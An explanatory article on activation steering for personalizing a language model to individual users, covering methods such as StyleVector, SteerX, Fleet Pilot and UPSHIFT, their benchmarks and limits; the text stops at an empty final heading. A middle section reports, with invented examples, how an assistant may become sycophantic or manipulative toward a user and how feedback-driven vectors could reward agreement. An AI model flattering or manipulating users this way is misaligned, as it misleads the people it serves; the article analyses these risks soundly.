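# Steering a language model for each user, and the limits of individual personalization

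## What it means to steer a model for one user

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies run these models as assistants for very large numbers of people, who don't all want the same thing. Suppose one user writes curt emails, with no greeting, two or three short sentences, and no sign-off. After she gives the assistant ten of these emails, its later drafts are curt too, although she never asks for short ones.

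Activation steering is one of several ways a company can get this result. While the model writes, software adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state, which shifts the text in a chosen direction. A steering vector made from one person's data and used only in that person's conversations is a user vector. A provider could keep one for every user, though this doesn't mean that any provider does.

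*Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses email as an example to introduce StyleVector, a method that stores one vector per user. The researchers left email out of their tests because it is private and they had no access to any. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) does include tests of steering a model's emails, and "short punchy sentences" was one of the 36 traits. But the vectors came from text that a model had written on instruction, not from a real person's emails. The case of the ten emails is close to what these researchers tested, but not quite the same.

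### Adding a vector at one layer

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers, of which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard description of this process. Each token has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. One part of the layer, attention, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and another part processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

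An activation is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. The list is the same length throughout a model, but that length ranges from a few hundred numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

Since the layers pass information along by addition, outside software can add something of its own. If h is the activation at the chosen layer and v is the steering vector, the model carries on with

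h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. With only three numbers per activation, an h of (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), a v of (−0.5, 0, 1.0) and a strength of 2 would give (1.0, −1.0, 2.5). Every later layer then works from the changed numbers. As Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a push in the middle of the model can still affect the choice of word at the end. In the email case, a vector that works would make a full stop likelier where the model would otherwise have gone on to a polite subordinate clause.

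Steering doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so one copy of the model can serve everybody, with a different vector for each conversation. Zhang and colleagues added their vector at a single layer, for every token the model generated after the prompt. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this worked best at about layer 15 or later.

At zero strength, the model writes as usual. Below zero, the text moves away from the person's style, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests a negative strength produced worse matches than no personalization. A higher strength makes the style more pronounced, but according to *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) it may also make the text less fluent or distort its content. Part of the reason is probably that most models rescale the stream before a layer reads it, so a very large vector shrinks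 the share that carries information about the email. Subbiah and colleagues searched for a good strength by trying whole numbers from 1 to 5 at two layers, then moving in steps of 0.1 around the best one. Another language model judged the output, and they kept the setting that showed the most of the trait among those that scored at least 75 out of 100 for coherence.

A provider with millions of users could hardly repeat such a search for each one. Zhang and colleagues used the same layer and strength for all users within each task. This is practical, but users' vectors can differ in length, in which case the same α changes some users' drafts much more than others'.

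A provider can also personalize only the strength of a shared vector. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) built one vector for each of several preferences and used the same vectors for every user. A slider set the strength. When asked where to eat dinner, the chatbot suggested Michelin restaurants at +100 on the cost scale and casual chains at −100. The provider only has to store a number on a named scale for each user, which anyone can understand. A user vector has no such label. Much of the research on steering concerns shared vectors, and its results only partly apply to user vectors.

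### The other ways to personalize

The oldest method is to add text to the model's input. The user may write an instruction ("keep my emails short"), or the assistant may keep a memory, meaning stored text about the user that it adds to the input in later conversations. A variant retrieves the user's most relevant old emails and inserts them as examples. Changes take effect at once. However, the added text makes the input longer for every request, and *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the service handles the person's raw records again each time. Instructions can also weaken over a long conversation, whereas software can reapply a vector at every token.

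An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the provider trains on one user's data and loads alongside the main model. It can hold more information than a vector can. But ten emails are very little to train on, and Du and colleagues argue that an adapter trained on so few examples tends to pick up their incidental features. If the user's habits change, the provider has to retrain the adapter.

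A provider can use a reward model to personalize which draft a user sees without changing how the language model writes. The language model writes several drafts, the reward model scores each for how well it would suit this user, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The reward model can be trained on the person's past choices, or it can be a general model with a description of the person in its prompt. Either way, it can only choose among the existing drafts, so if every draft of an email opens with "I hope this finds you well", the one the user sees will too.

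The table compares these methods with user vectors. The times, and the sizes for stored text and adapters, are from Zhang and colleagues, who compared time and storage on four of their six writing tasks with the same Llama 2 model. The size of a vector is from Du and colleagues, whose model has 4,096 two-byte numbers per activation.

| Method | Stored for each user | Cost | Readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
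| Instructions, memory, old texts | Text, 0.1 to 0.8 MB | About a second of preparation; longer input at every request | Yes, by anyone with access |
| Adapter | About 17 MB of weights | One to two minutes of training; loading time before use | Only with special tools |
| Reward model | A trained scorer, or a text profile for a general one | Several drafts written and scored for each one sent | The profile yes, the trained scorer no |
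| User vector | 8,192 bytes | 12 to 27 seconds of preparation; one addition per token | Only with special tools |

The vector clearly takes less storage, but the results on speed are mixed. Retrieval was faster than steering on two of the four tasks that Zhang and colleagues timed, including book and product reviews, where users had little history to search. Du and colleagues keep up to a hundred vectors per user and look up the best ones for each request, which made their model 6 to 16 percent slower than it was without steering. They also keep retrieved text in the prompt while steering, so a provider can combine the methods.

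### Reading what the provider has stored

A user can correct or delete a saved note such as "prefers short emails, no greeting" if the company shows it to her. An outside auditor can also read it. This is a large advantage of text, and it is easy to overlook when comparing storage sizes.

Adapters are harder to interpret. Their weights carry information about the data they were trained on, according to *W2T* (2026), but that information is difficult to decode. Tools built for the original model may miss part of what an adapter adds, which *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) treats as a safety concern. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) takes another approach and trains a model to answer questions in ordinary language about how its own weights have changed.

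People can't interpret a user vector just by looking at it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) write in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that activations, "as raw numbers, are illegible to a human reader". But there are ways to extract some information from a user vector. Zhang and colleagues took one user's vector and looked for the tokens in that user's old headlines that matched it best. The top five were a colon, "ips", "for", "What" and "Need", which fits a writer fond of headlines such as "Tips for the Screening Process" and "What Parents Need to Know". An auditor would need the user's texts to repeat this analysis.

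Newer tools describe activations in sentences. A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains for general readers, pairs a model that describes an activation in words with a second model that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. A closer reconstruction is supposed to indicate a better description. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a related tool that answers questions about activations, or about the difference between two of them. A user vector is usually a difference of that kind, so in principle both tools apply. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) come nearest to testing this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They injected steering vectors for 58 concepts into a small model and checked whether the descriptions named the concept. Their improved tool did so more often when it was given several layers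 at once, but its sensitivity fell again after it was trained to make fewer false claims. The test used only concepts that have names, and many of the habits that make up one person's way of writing have none.

Steering vectors that point in different directions may still have similar effects, a problem that better descriptions may not solve. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, built two vectors for the same trait by different methods and measured their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. For one model's sentiment vectors it was −0.54, yet the texts they produced had nearly the same scores. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two vectors with very little effect would also produce similar scores. Still, an auditor should not treat a difference in direction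 from a harmful vector as proof that a user's vector is harmless. It is safer to examine what the model writes with the vector switched on.

### Welcome adaptation, sycophancy and manipulation

Suppose the woman with the curt emails has drafted an email to a supplier, complaining that it missed a deadline on the 4th. The contract she attached gives the deadline as the 14th. She asks the assistant whether the email is ready to send.

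"Contract says the 14th. Don't send" would be welcome adaptation, because it matches her style and gives the same content any other user should get. "Strong email, send it" is just as short, but it is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user more than the facts or the merits support. Suppose instead that the assistant has stored data showing that she worries about seeming weak at work, and it replies, "People already think you're a pushover. Send it now." This is manipulation, which means changing what people believe or do by exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. Sycophancy and manipulation can overlap, since praise can also exploit someone's insecurity. But sycophancy supports what the user already thinks or wants, while manipulation can also push her toward something she never intended, such as a purchase that benefits the provider.

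A model that reaffirms a user's false claim may be sycophantic, or it may be confused. Bazzani and Mossing distinguish the two by whether the model internally represents the claim as false. The user is misinformed in both cases, but each needs a different fix from the provider, because removing a user vector will not correct a confusion that exists without it.

Steering for one user can unintentionally shift a model from the first reply to the second. Ten curt emails may also be impatient ones from someone who dislikes contradiction, and a vector that captures how they differ from neutral text can pick up that attitude along with the curt style. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not fully separate style from content, and that a single vector can combine several aspects of style. Feedback can cause the same shift. In one version of Bo and colleagues' chatbot, the software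 adjusts the steering strength in the background according to the sentiment of the user's replies. This seems harmless when the vector concerns restaurant prices, but if it affected how often the model disagrees, the same feedback loop would reward agreement.

### Rules that hold for every user

Global norms are the rules that a provider applies to every user, regardless of the user's preferences. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, separates these rules from defaults that users or developers can change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives examples of both. A request for help with a bomb is subject to a hard boundary. The rule against abuse is only a default, so a user who asks for a roast, meaning comic insults about themselves, should generally get one.

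*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator thezvi, lists "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" among the user-level defaults in an early 2025 version of the spec. Under that scheme, a user who wants flattery may ask for it. Such a request is deliberate and can be read later, whereas users never ask for the traits a steering vector captures from ten emails.

A ranking of rules and requests also doesn't deal with vectors directly, because it tells the model which text instruction to follow when two conflict. A user vector is a set of numbers added to the residual stream, and the model can't recognize it as a request and refuse it. The provider has to decide what should stay the same for every user before it builds the vectors. It also needs to know how personalization could go wrong and how it would find out, since the user may like the result and have no reason to complain.

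## How a few examples become a user vector

Most methods build a user vector by subtracting the model's activations on one text from its activations on another. The two texts, called a contrast pair, differ in the wanted trait. For the woman with the curt emails, one half of each pair is an email she wrote. The other half would be the same email from somebody with no particular style. Nobody has that email, so researchers need a stand-in, and their choice affects what ends up in the vector.

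### StyleVector, step by step

In StyleVector, the method of Zhang and colleagues, a general-purpose language model writes the stand-in. The method needs a history of tasks and the texts the user wrote for them, such as ten subject lines and the ten emails written to go with them. The model receives each task, with no information about the user, and writes its own answer. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write these answers and steered Llama 2. Other models also worked, and more powerful ones tended to write more suitable neutral text.

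Say one of the woman's emails has the subject "Invoice 2207" and reads "Attached. Please pay by Friday." The neutral version probably has a greeting, a sentence of thanks and a sign-off. The model that the provider wants to steer now reads the task followed by her email, and then the task followed by the neutral one. Software records the activation at the last token of each text, at one chosen layer, and subtracts:

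dᵢ = h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the task, yᵢ is the user's text and ŷᵢ is the neutral text. The last token is a reasonable place to take the reading because attention can bring information there from all earlier tokens. Both emails concern the same invoice, so most of the content should cancel, leaving her writing style.

A single difference also contains the accidents of one email. The software therefore averages over all n items in the history:

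v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

This average is the user vector. When she asks for a new draft, the software adds the vector at the same layer, as h′ = h + αv. Preparing the vector requires writing the neutral answers and making two passes through the model for each old email, but no training.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two other ways to get a direction from the same activations. Logistic regression trains a simple classifier to tell the user's texts from the neutral ones. It finds the w that minimizes

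Σ log(1 + exp(−cⱼ aⱼ·w))

where aⱼ is an activation and cⱼ is +1 for the user's texts and −1 for the neutral ones. The software then rescales w to length one and uses it as the vector. Principal component analysis instead looks for the direction of length one along which the differences are largest, by maximizing Σ (dᵢ·v)².

Because the second formula uses squares, a direction and its opposite get the same score, so someone has to work out which of the two matches the user's preferences. Squaring also makes opposite differences add up, whereas they would cancel in an average. If half of her emails were much longer than the neutral versions and half much shorter, the average would show almost no preference about length, but the principal component might mostly reflect length.

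*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compares such choices in an idealized case, where one ideal vector turns every negative example into its positive counterpart. The mean difference recovers that vector. Principal components often miss it, and a classifier finds roughly the right direction but makes the vector too short. The length matters less in StyleVector, which rescales the classifier's result. Rescaling also gives all users' vectors the same length, which helps a provider that uses one steering strength for everybody. Zhang and colleagues found that all three versions improved on the unsteered model, and they made the simple average their default.

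### Whether the vector holds style

To test whether the vector responds to style, Zhang and colleagues had a GPT model rewrite one user's old headlines and then recomputed the vector from the results. When the rewrite added exclamation marks, the steered model wrote "Tips for Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: A Must-Read for Parents!" When the rewrite removed colons, it wrote "5 Tips to Keep Your Teen Safe Online". The subjects of the old headlines were meant to stay the same, so the vector seems to respond to style, at least for this user.

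The researchers also grouped all users' vectors by similarity. The writers in one group opened headlines with a number and closed them with a tag such as "(PHOTOS)", on subjects ranging from house prices to opera. For another group, the researchers point to a shared punctuation habit, but all six headlines they print from it are about American politics, so topic could explain the grouping just as well.

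In a further test, a classifier separated users' own texts from the neutral ones at every layer, scoring above 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But GPT-3.5 wrote all the neutral texts, so the classifier may only have learned to tell its writing from people's. For the same reason, every user's vector probably includes a push away from GPT-3.5's style that isn't specific to that user.

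### How many examples it takes

Ten emails is a short history for this research. Users in Zhang and colleagues' data averaged about 18 past tweets, 34 reviews or 287 headlines, depending on the task.

A made-up example shows why the number matters. The figures are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose every difference dᵢ is the true style s plus random noise three times as long as s, and the noise in one email has nothing to do with the noise in the next. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost at right angles to each other. The noise in the average then has a length of about 3|s|/√n, and by Pythagoras the cosine similarity between the user vector and the true style is

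cos(v, s) ≈ 1/√(1 + 9/n)

That gives 0.32 for one example, 0.60 for five and 0.86 for 25. For the ten emails it is 0.73, so the vector is usable but still noisy.

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) gives some support to the assumption that noise shrinks in this way. It proves that the total variance of a difference of means falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random samples. The theorem holds one side of the contrast fixed, but the same algebra applies to an average of independent differences.

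The factor of three is arbitrary, and the real factor seems to depend on the trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tested how the number of examples affects shared vectors. For each behavior, the researcher built a reference vector from 500 contrast pairs and compared it with vectors built from smaller random subsets, drawing 25 subsets of each size. Cosine similarity to the reference generally rose with subset size, but much faster for some behaviors than for others, so a provider can't expect one minimum number of emails to suit every user. The similarities are slightly inflated because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference.

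Noise also affects which steering strength works best. In the illustration, a vector from one example is about 3.2 times as long as s, and nearly all of that length is noise. A vector from 25 examples is 1.2 times as long. At the same α, both push equally far toward the true style, but the one-example vector pushes much further in a random direction. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar pattern when it tested vectors built from different numbers of examples at strengths from 1 to 10. Vectors from few examples worked best at low strengths. Those from many examples kept improving as the strength rose, and the text became incoherent only at higher strengths. The raw differences also got smaller as examples were added, yet steering improved. This suggests using a lower strength for new users than for those with long histories.

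### What averaging can't remove

More examples help only with noise that varies from one email to the next. Now suppose each difference also contains the same unwanted part every time, half as long as s and at right angles to it. It could be a topic the user always writes about, or a liking for agreement. The cosine becomes

cos(v, s) ≈ 1/√(1 + 0.25 + 9/n)

which never exceeds 0.89, however many examples the provider collects. The table, again an illustration, also shows how closely the vector matches the unwanted part.

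| Examples | Match with style, noise only | Match with style, unwanted part added | Match with the unwanted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The last column is worrying because, as the history grows, the vector more accurately captures both the woman's curtness and whatever came with it. With a cosine as high as 0.89, her drafts would probably sound right, but the vector would still push half as far toward agreement as toward her style. Raising α would increase both effects.

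Topic survives the subtraction, even though both emails in a pair answer the same task, because the neutral model is given only the subject line, not the Friday deadline, the supplier's name or last month's dispute. If she writes about such things every week, they show up in every difference. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this leftover content "semantic residue" and describes it as a weakness of StyleVector and similar methods.

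Their own method, GLASS, uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. Each feature ideally stands for one recognizable thing. GLASS averages the features over every token the user has written, then converts the result back into an activation to use as a general style vector. When the researchers changed the topics and lengths in users' histories, performance fell less with these vectors than with older ones. However, the general vector is made without subtraction, so it depends on topics varying enough between texts to average out, which they may not do for someone who writes only to suppliers.

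GLASS uses a more specific vector alongside the user's general one. It clusters the user's past tasks by the words they contain and builds a separate vector for each cluster, so that formal emails and forum posts aren't averaged together. For a new request, it applies the general vector and the nearest cluster's vector at different layers.

### Keeping only the words that carry preference

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, start from the observation that much of what a person writes says little about them. Stock phrases and connecting words go into the average along with everything else. SteerX therefore scores each token in an old text by how much easier it is to predict for a model that has seen the rest of the user's history:

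Δ = log p(token | task, other history) − log p(token | task)

In "Attached. Please pay by Friday", the full stop after the first word would probably score high, because the woman's other emails contain many one-word sentences. SteerX keeps tokens that score above a threshold. The researchers set it at 1.0 for product reviews, so the history must make a token about 2.7 times as likely. For Reddit posts they set it at 0.7, or about twice as likely.

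A language model turns the scattered tokens into a short description of the user, because the tokens alone don't form a coherent text for a model to read. In one example, it describes a reviewer's texts as often including star ratings and balancing general impressions with details. SteerX then builds the vector from two differences: the one StyleVector uses, between the user's text and the neutral text, and another between the description and the neutral text. Zhao and colleagues gave the description 60 percent of the weight for reviews and 90 percent for Reddit posts.

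SteerX assumes that whatever a person's history makes more predictable is a preference. This works well for excluding boilerplate, which is easy to predict with or without the history, but less well for excluding a constant topic. If the woman writes to the same supplier every week, her history makes the supplier's name far more predictable, and SteerX would count the name as part of her taste. It would also count a habit of impatience.

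A description of curt writing also isn't itself curt. "This user writes short sentences and avoids greetings" is a polite, complete sentence, and its activation may differ from that of a real curt email in ways that have nothing to do with the user. An auditor could read the description, though, which is a clear benefit.

### One direction for each past interaction

Using a single average also assumes that a person wants the same thing every time. The woman may be curt with suppliers and warm with her team, and the average of the two might suit neither. *Fints* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead stores a separate direction for each past interaction and combines a few of them when a request comes in.

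They also use a different contrast. The model reads an old request twice, once with related texts from the user's history and once with random texts from other people, so no model needs to write a neutral answer. The software subtracts one set of activations from the other at two points within a layer, after attention and after the part that processes each token separately. It stores both differences, along with a numerical summary of the texts for looking them up later.

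For a new request, Fints finds the most similar stored interactions and can weight their directions by similarity. Similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, for example, would give weights of 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125. An email to a supplier would then draw mainly on earlier emails to suppliers.

Fleet Pilot, the later version from Du and colleagues, ends both readings with the same recorded response, so the response text can't differ between them. The software averages over all the response's tokens, whereas Fints used only the last one, and it keeps the old interaction out of its own related texts. Fleet Pilot avoids one problem with StyleVector because both readings contain human writing, so a general difference between people and GPT-3.5 has no obvious way to enter the vector.

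The two readings also differ in ways unrelated to preference, and Fleet Pilot's directions reflect preference only if the effects of those differences average out to zero. Du and colleagues state this condition and add that the topic, length and factual content of the inserted texts may all violate it. Topic seems especially likely to, because the software picks the user's texts for their resemblance to the request but picks other people's at random, so the user's texts will nearly always be closer to the subject. Part of each direction may therefore reflect how relevant the context is rather than what the user likes.

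Selecting a few directions also brings back some of the noise. Under the assumptions of the illustration, an average of 100 directions would have a cosine of 0.96 with the true style, but an average of the best five would have only 0.60. Selection may still be worthwhile if the user's style varies between situations, or if each direction is cleaner than the illustration assumes. In Du and colleagues' tests, Fleet Pilot performed almost as well when they cut histories to about six interactions. But its prompt also included some of the user's old texts, which may partly explain this result.

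### Vectors that learn from feedback

All of these methods learn from what a person has written, but people don't always want an assistant to write the way they do. Someone who types short questions may like long answers. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) looks instead at how people correct the assistant. If a user replies "make it shorter", the model's activations during its next answer show the effect of that correction.

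UPSHIFT subtracts the activation for the first answer from the activation for the corrected one, then averages these differences over the user's conversations. The corrected answer can be the one after the first correction or the final one, and the activation can come from the first token or be averaged over the whole answer. UPSHIFT needs no neutral text because the model wrote both answers.

Wang and colleagues assume that a user's preference recurs across conversations while other details vary. One correction may fix a fact and another may move on to a new subject, so the average should keep only what they have in common. But the second answer always comes later in a conversation than the first, which could also add a constant part to the average, and the researchers include checks for this. A harder problem is that some constant parts are real preferences. If a user objects whenever the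 assistant disagrees, and the assistant gives way, the step toward agreement recurs in every conversation, and UPSHIFT is meant to keep such steps. A later section covers separate evidence that people do tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep updating the vectors while the assistant is in use. Their assistant offers reminders and suggestions unprompted. It stores a direction and a strength for each of five categories of preference, such as when to interrupt, how much to do without asking, and how to phrase things. The user can accept, reject or ignore a suggestion, rate each category from 1 to 5, and explain in words what was wrong.

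A rejected or ignored suggestion, or a rating below 3, triggers an update. The assistant's unwelcome message becomes the negative example and the user's explanation the positive one. The software keeps a running average of the activations for each side and subtracts one from the other to get the direction. It also raises the strength for any category that drew a complaint, up to a fixed limit, and lets it fade when no recent feedback supports it. All five directions, each multiplied by its strength, then go into the same sum:

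h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₅v₅

The strengths are labeled, so a provider can see when the one for phrasing has gone up. But the contrast is rough, because a complaint like "Just give me the time" isn't an example of a good reminder. Every direction may therefore contain some of the difference between an annoyed user and a polite assistant. A bare rejection can also raise the strength of a category without adding any text about what the user wants, so the assistant may push harder in a direction that was already wrong. The fading and the upper limit reduce that risk, but they apply equally to justified and unreasonable complaints.

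### Fitting a vector to a single example

A steering vector can also be found without averaging. The post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes a method that needs very little data. The researcher picks one input and one target text and starts with some vector. Gradient descent, the procedure also used to train models, then adjusts the vector in small steps to make the steered model as likely as possible to produce the target. The same procedure can make a text less likely, or make one text more likely and another less likely at the same time.

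For the woman with the curt emails, a provider could train a vector to raise the probability of "Attached. Please pay by Friday" and lower that of the neutral version. This takes more computing than a subtraction, since every training step needs a backward pass through the model. It also assumes that a vector that makes one of her emails more likely will do the same for her others. Because the vector has thousands of adjustable numbers and is fitted to only one short text, it could easily capture details such as invoices and Fridays instead of her curt style.

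The post did find vectors that carried over from one example to many others, but these were for behaviors of the model rather than a person's style, and the results varied widely with the example. The author suggests testing each vector on a few more inputs before relying on it. Here, that would mean holding back some of the ten emails.

One of the post's experiments shows that such a vector can remove a phrase without changing the behavior that accompanies it. When researchers started a small model's response with a false statement, such as that Einstein was best known as a musician, the model tended to add "Just kidding!" and then correct itself. Steering removed the phrase, but the model still switched to the correct facts, now without any warning. A vector built from contrast pairs had the same effect, so the problem isn't limited to this method. Similarly, a vector that removes every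 "I hope this finds you well" from the woman's drafts may leave them just as long.

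## Benchmark tests of steering for individual users

Researchers usually test a user vector by holding back some of the person's own texts. The steered model gets the task that went with one of them, such as a subject line, and software compares the result with what the person really wrote. The most common scores count shared words. ROUGE-1 counts them in any order, while ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has m words, the draft d words and the original r words, then

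ROUGE-L = 2m / (d + r)

A score of 1 means identical wording. METEOR, a related measure, also accepts synonyms and other forms of a word.

Suppose the held-back text is "Attached. Please pay by Friday", from the woman with the curt emails. The draft "Please find attached the invoice. Please pay by Friday" contains all five of her words in order, so it scores 10/14, or 0.71. "Invoice attached. Payment due Friday" sounds much more like her, but it shares only two words in order and scores 0.40. A model can therefore score higher by guessing her words than by matching her style.

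### Gains from StyleVector

Zhang and colleagues tested StyleVector with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on six tasks from LaMP and LongLaMP, two public collections of texts grouped by author. The table gives the ROUGE-L scores. The column for old texts shows the better of two search methods, each of which put two of the user's texts in the prompt. The adapter column shows the better of two training methods.

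| Task | No personalization | Old texts in prompt | Adapter | StyleVector | Gain over no personalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.2056 | 0.2035 | 0.2038 | 0.2060 | 0.2% |
| News headlines | 0.0398 | 0.0403 | 0.0407 | 0.0411 | 3.2% |
| Topic writing | 0.1299 | 0.1256 | 0.1303 | 0.1361 | 4.7% |
| Reviews | 0.1380 | 0.1391 | 0.1364 | 0.1448 | 5.0% |
| Tweets | 0.2506 | 0.2571 | 0.2341 | 0.2827 | 12.8% |
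| Scholarly titles | 0.1086 | 0.0919 | 0.1100 | 0.1366 | 25.8% |

StyleVector scored highest on every task and needed far less storage than an adapter. But its largest absolute gain, on tweets, was only 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the methods it was compared with were weak. On three of the six tasks, putting the user's old texts in the prompt gave worse scores than no personalization.

The gains also depend heavily on the model. Chen and colleagues reran StyleVector on Llama 3 with five old texts per user. It improved scholarly titles by only 1.5 percent but headlines by 16 percent, roughly the reverse of the original result. Unsteered Llama 3 already scored 0.39 on titles, while Llama 2 had scored 0.11. One possible explanation is that the vectors mostly corrected a general habit of Llama 2, such as opening with "Here is a possible title", which a vector made from any researcher's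 texts would do.

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge how personal the texts were. On titles, StyleVector raised the judge's score from 1.13 to 2.02, although word overlap had barely changed. The two scores measure different things, and neither is a rating by the people whose style the model was imitating.

### Short histories and changing preferences

Du and colleagues keep some of the user's old texts in the prompt while steering, so Fleet Pilot's scores reflect the effects of both. Their runs with the old texts but no steering give a rough idea of how much each contributes.

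| Task | No personalization | Best result with old texts alone | Fleet Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.143 | 0.167 | 0.182 |
| Abstracts (ROUGE-1) | 0.350 | 0.377 | 0.399 |
| Choosing web functions (accuracy) | 60% | 84% | 86% |

Old texts alone produce more than half of the total gain on the two writing tasks. They produce nearly all of it on the third task, where the model picks the right web function for a user's request and fills in its settings.

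To simulate new users, Du and colleagues cut each user's history in the abstract-writing task to about six texts. Fleet Pilot scored 0.392 with these short histories, compared with 0.397 with about 59 texts. The best adapter also lost little, scoring 0.376 with six texts and 0.383 with 59. Long histories don't seem to help much on this task. A simpler steering method nearly matched Fleet Pilot on ROUGE-1 and beat it on ROUGE-L at every history length.

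To test changing preferences, they split headlines into three periods and let each method use only earlier texts. Fleet Pilot had the best ROUGE-1 score in every period, by between 0.002 and 0.013. However, the three headlines they print to illustrate one user's changes are about parenthood, a documentary and an earthquake. Those are changes of subject, which a method that looks up similar old texts should handle well. A harder test would be a user who used to like long answers and now wants short ones.

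### Which traits respond to steering

Subbiah and colleagues tested traits separately, whereas the tests so far score a person's whole style at once. They made a steering vector for each of 36 traits and tried the vectors on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. A judge model scored the strength of the trait and the coherence of the text, each from 0 to 100.

In both models, the ten most effective traits included bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. The ten least effective in both included tweet style, third-person perspective, question-and-answer format, rhyme, conditional expressions and screenplay format. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that steering works best for traits that affect the whole text and that models already tend toward. Rhyme, by contrast, matters mainly at the ends of lines. Emojis worked very well in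 Qwen but not in Llama, and the reverse was true of onomatopoeia. When steering failed, Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often showed no sign of the trait.

These were the best cases, because the researchers tuned and tested the vectors on the same kind of short question, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. When they applied the vectors to emails and summaries, many traits weakened, especially in summaries. Second-person narrative and headers transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became much stronger. A different judge scored the emails and summaries on a different scale, which may account for part of the change. Still, a provider shouldn't assume that a vector built from the woman's emails will also make her meeting summaries curt.

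Combining vectors caused larger problems. With two at once, the average trait score fell by 16 to 40 points, depending on the model and the method of combination. Methods that kept each vector's own strength left coherence between 37 and 65, well below the researchers' threshold of 75. Coherence stayed above the threshold only when they scaled all vectors to length one and added their average:

h′ = h + α · (v₁/|v₁| + … + vₙ/|vₙ|) / n

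The formula may explain why this is safer but weaker. With four vectors, each trait gets a quarter of the push it would get alone. If the vectors are at right angles, the total push is half that of a single vector. In the tests on emails and summaries, coherence rose as the researchers added vectors, but the traits faded. With four traits, the output from most methods showed either none of the traits or their opposites. A higher α might help, but it would be another setting to tune.

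A user vector partly avoids this problem because it comes from texts in which the person's habits already occur together. The problem could return if a provider added a second vector to the same conversation, such as a shared one meant to keep the model honest.

### Predicting whether steering will work

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, studied how steering success depends on the trait, the prompt and the steering strength. They steered three small models toward 150 traits and had a language model label 1.4 million outputs as too weakly steered, successful or too strongly steered. Only 11 to 23 percent were successful, depending on the model and vector type. These rates include outputs at strengths that were far too low or too high, so a tuned system would do better.

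Surface traits, such as emojis and capitals, had the lowest success rates, at 7 to 15 percent. Behaviors such as asking a clarifying question reached 13 to 30 percent. Capitals did well in the 36-trait study, where Subbiah and colleagues tuned the strength for each trait. That tuning may explain the difference, since a trait that works only within a narrow range of strengths can do well after tuning and badly on average. Many habits in a person's writing style are surface traits, so using one strength for all users may work poorly for those habits.

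Fan and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome from at most the first six tokens. They compared the steered activations with those of the unsteered model reading the same tokens, and classified the difference with a set of decision trees. On traits left out of its training, the classifier scored about 0.7 on macro-F1, a measure that averages accuracy over the three outcomes and reaches 1 when every prediction is right. It caught about nine in ten cases of excessive steering, but it mistook 20 to 37 percent of successes for steering that was too weak.

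When the classifier chose which strengths to try, the search found a working strength almost as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11 percent as many tokens. This could make tuning for each user practical. But the search still needs a way to check whether a strength worked, and it is much easier to check whether a text contains emojis than whether it sounds like a particular person.

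### Steering compared with prompting

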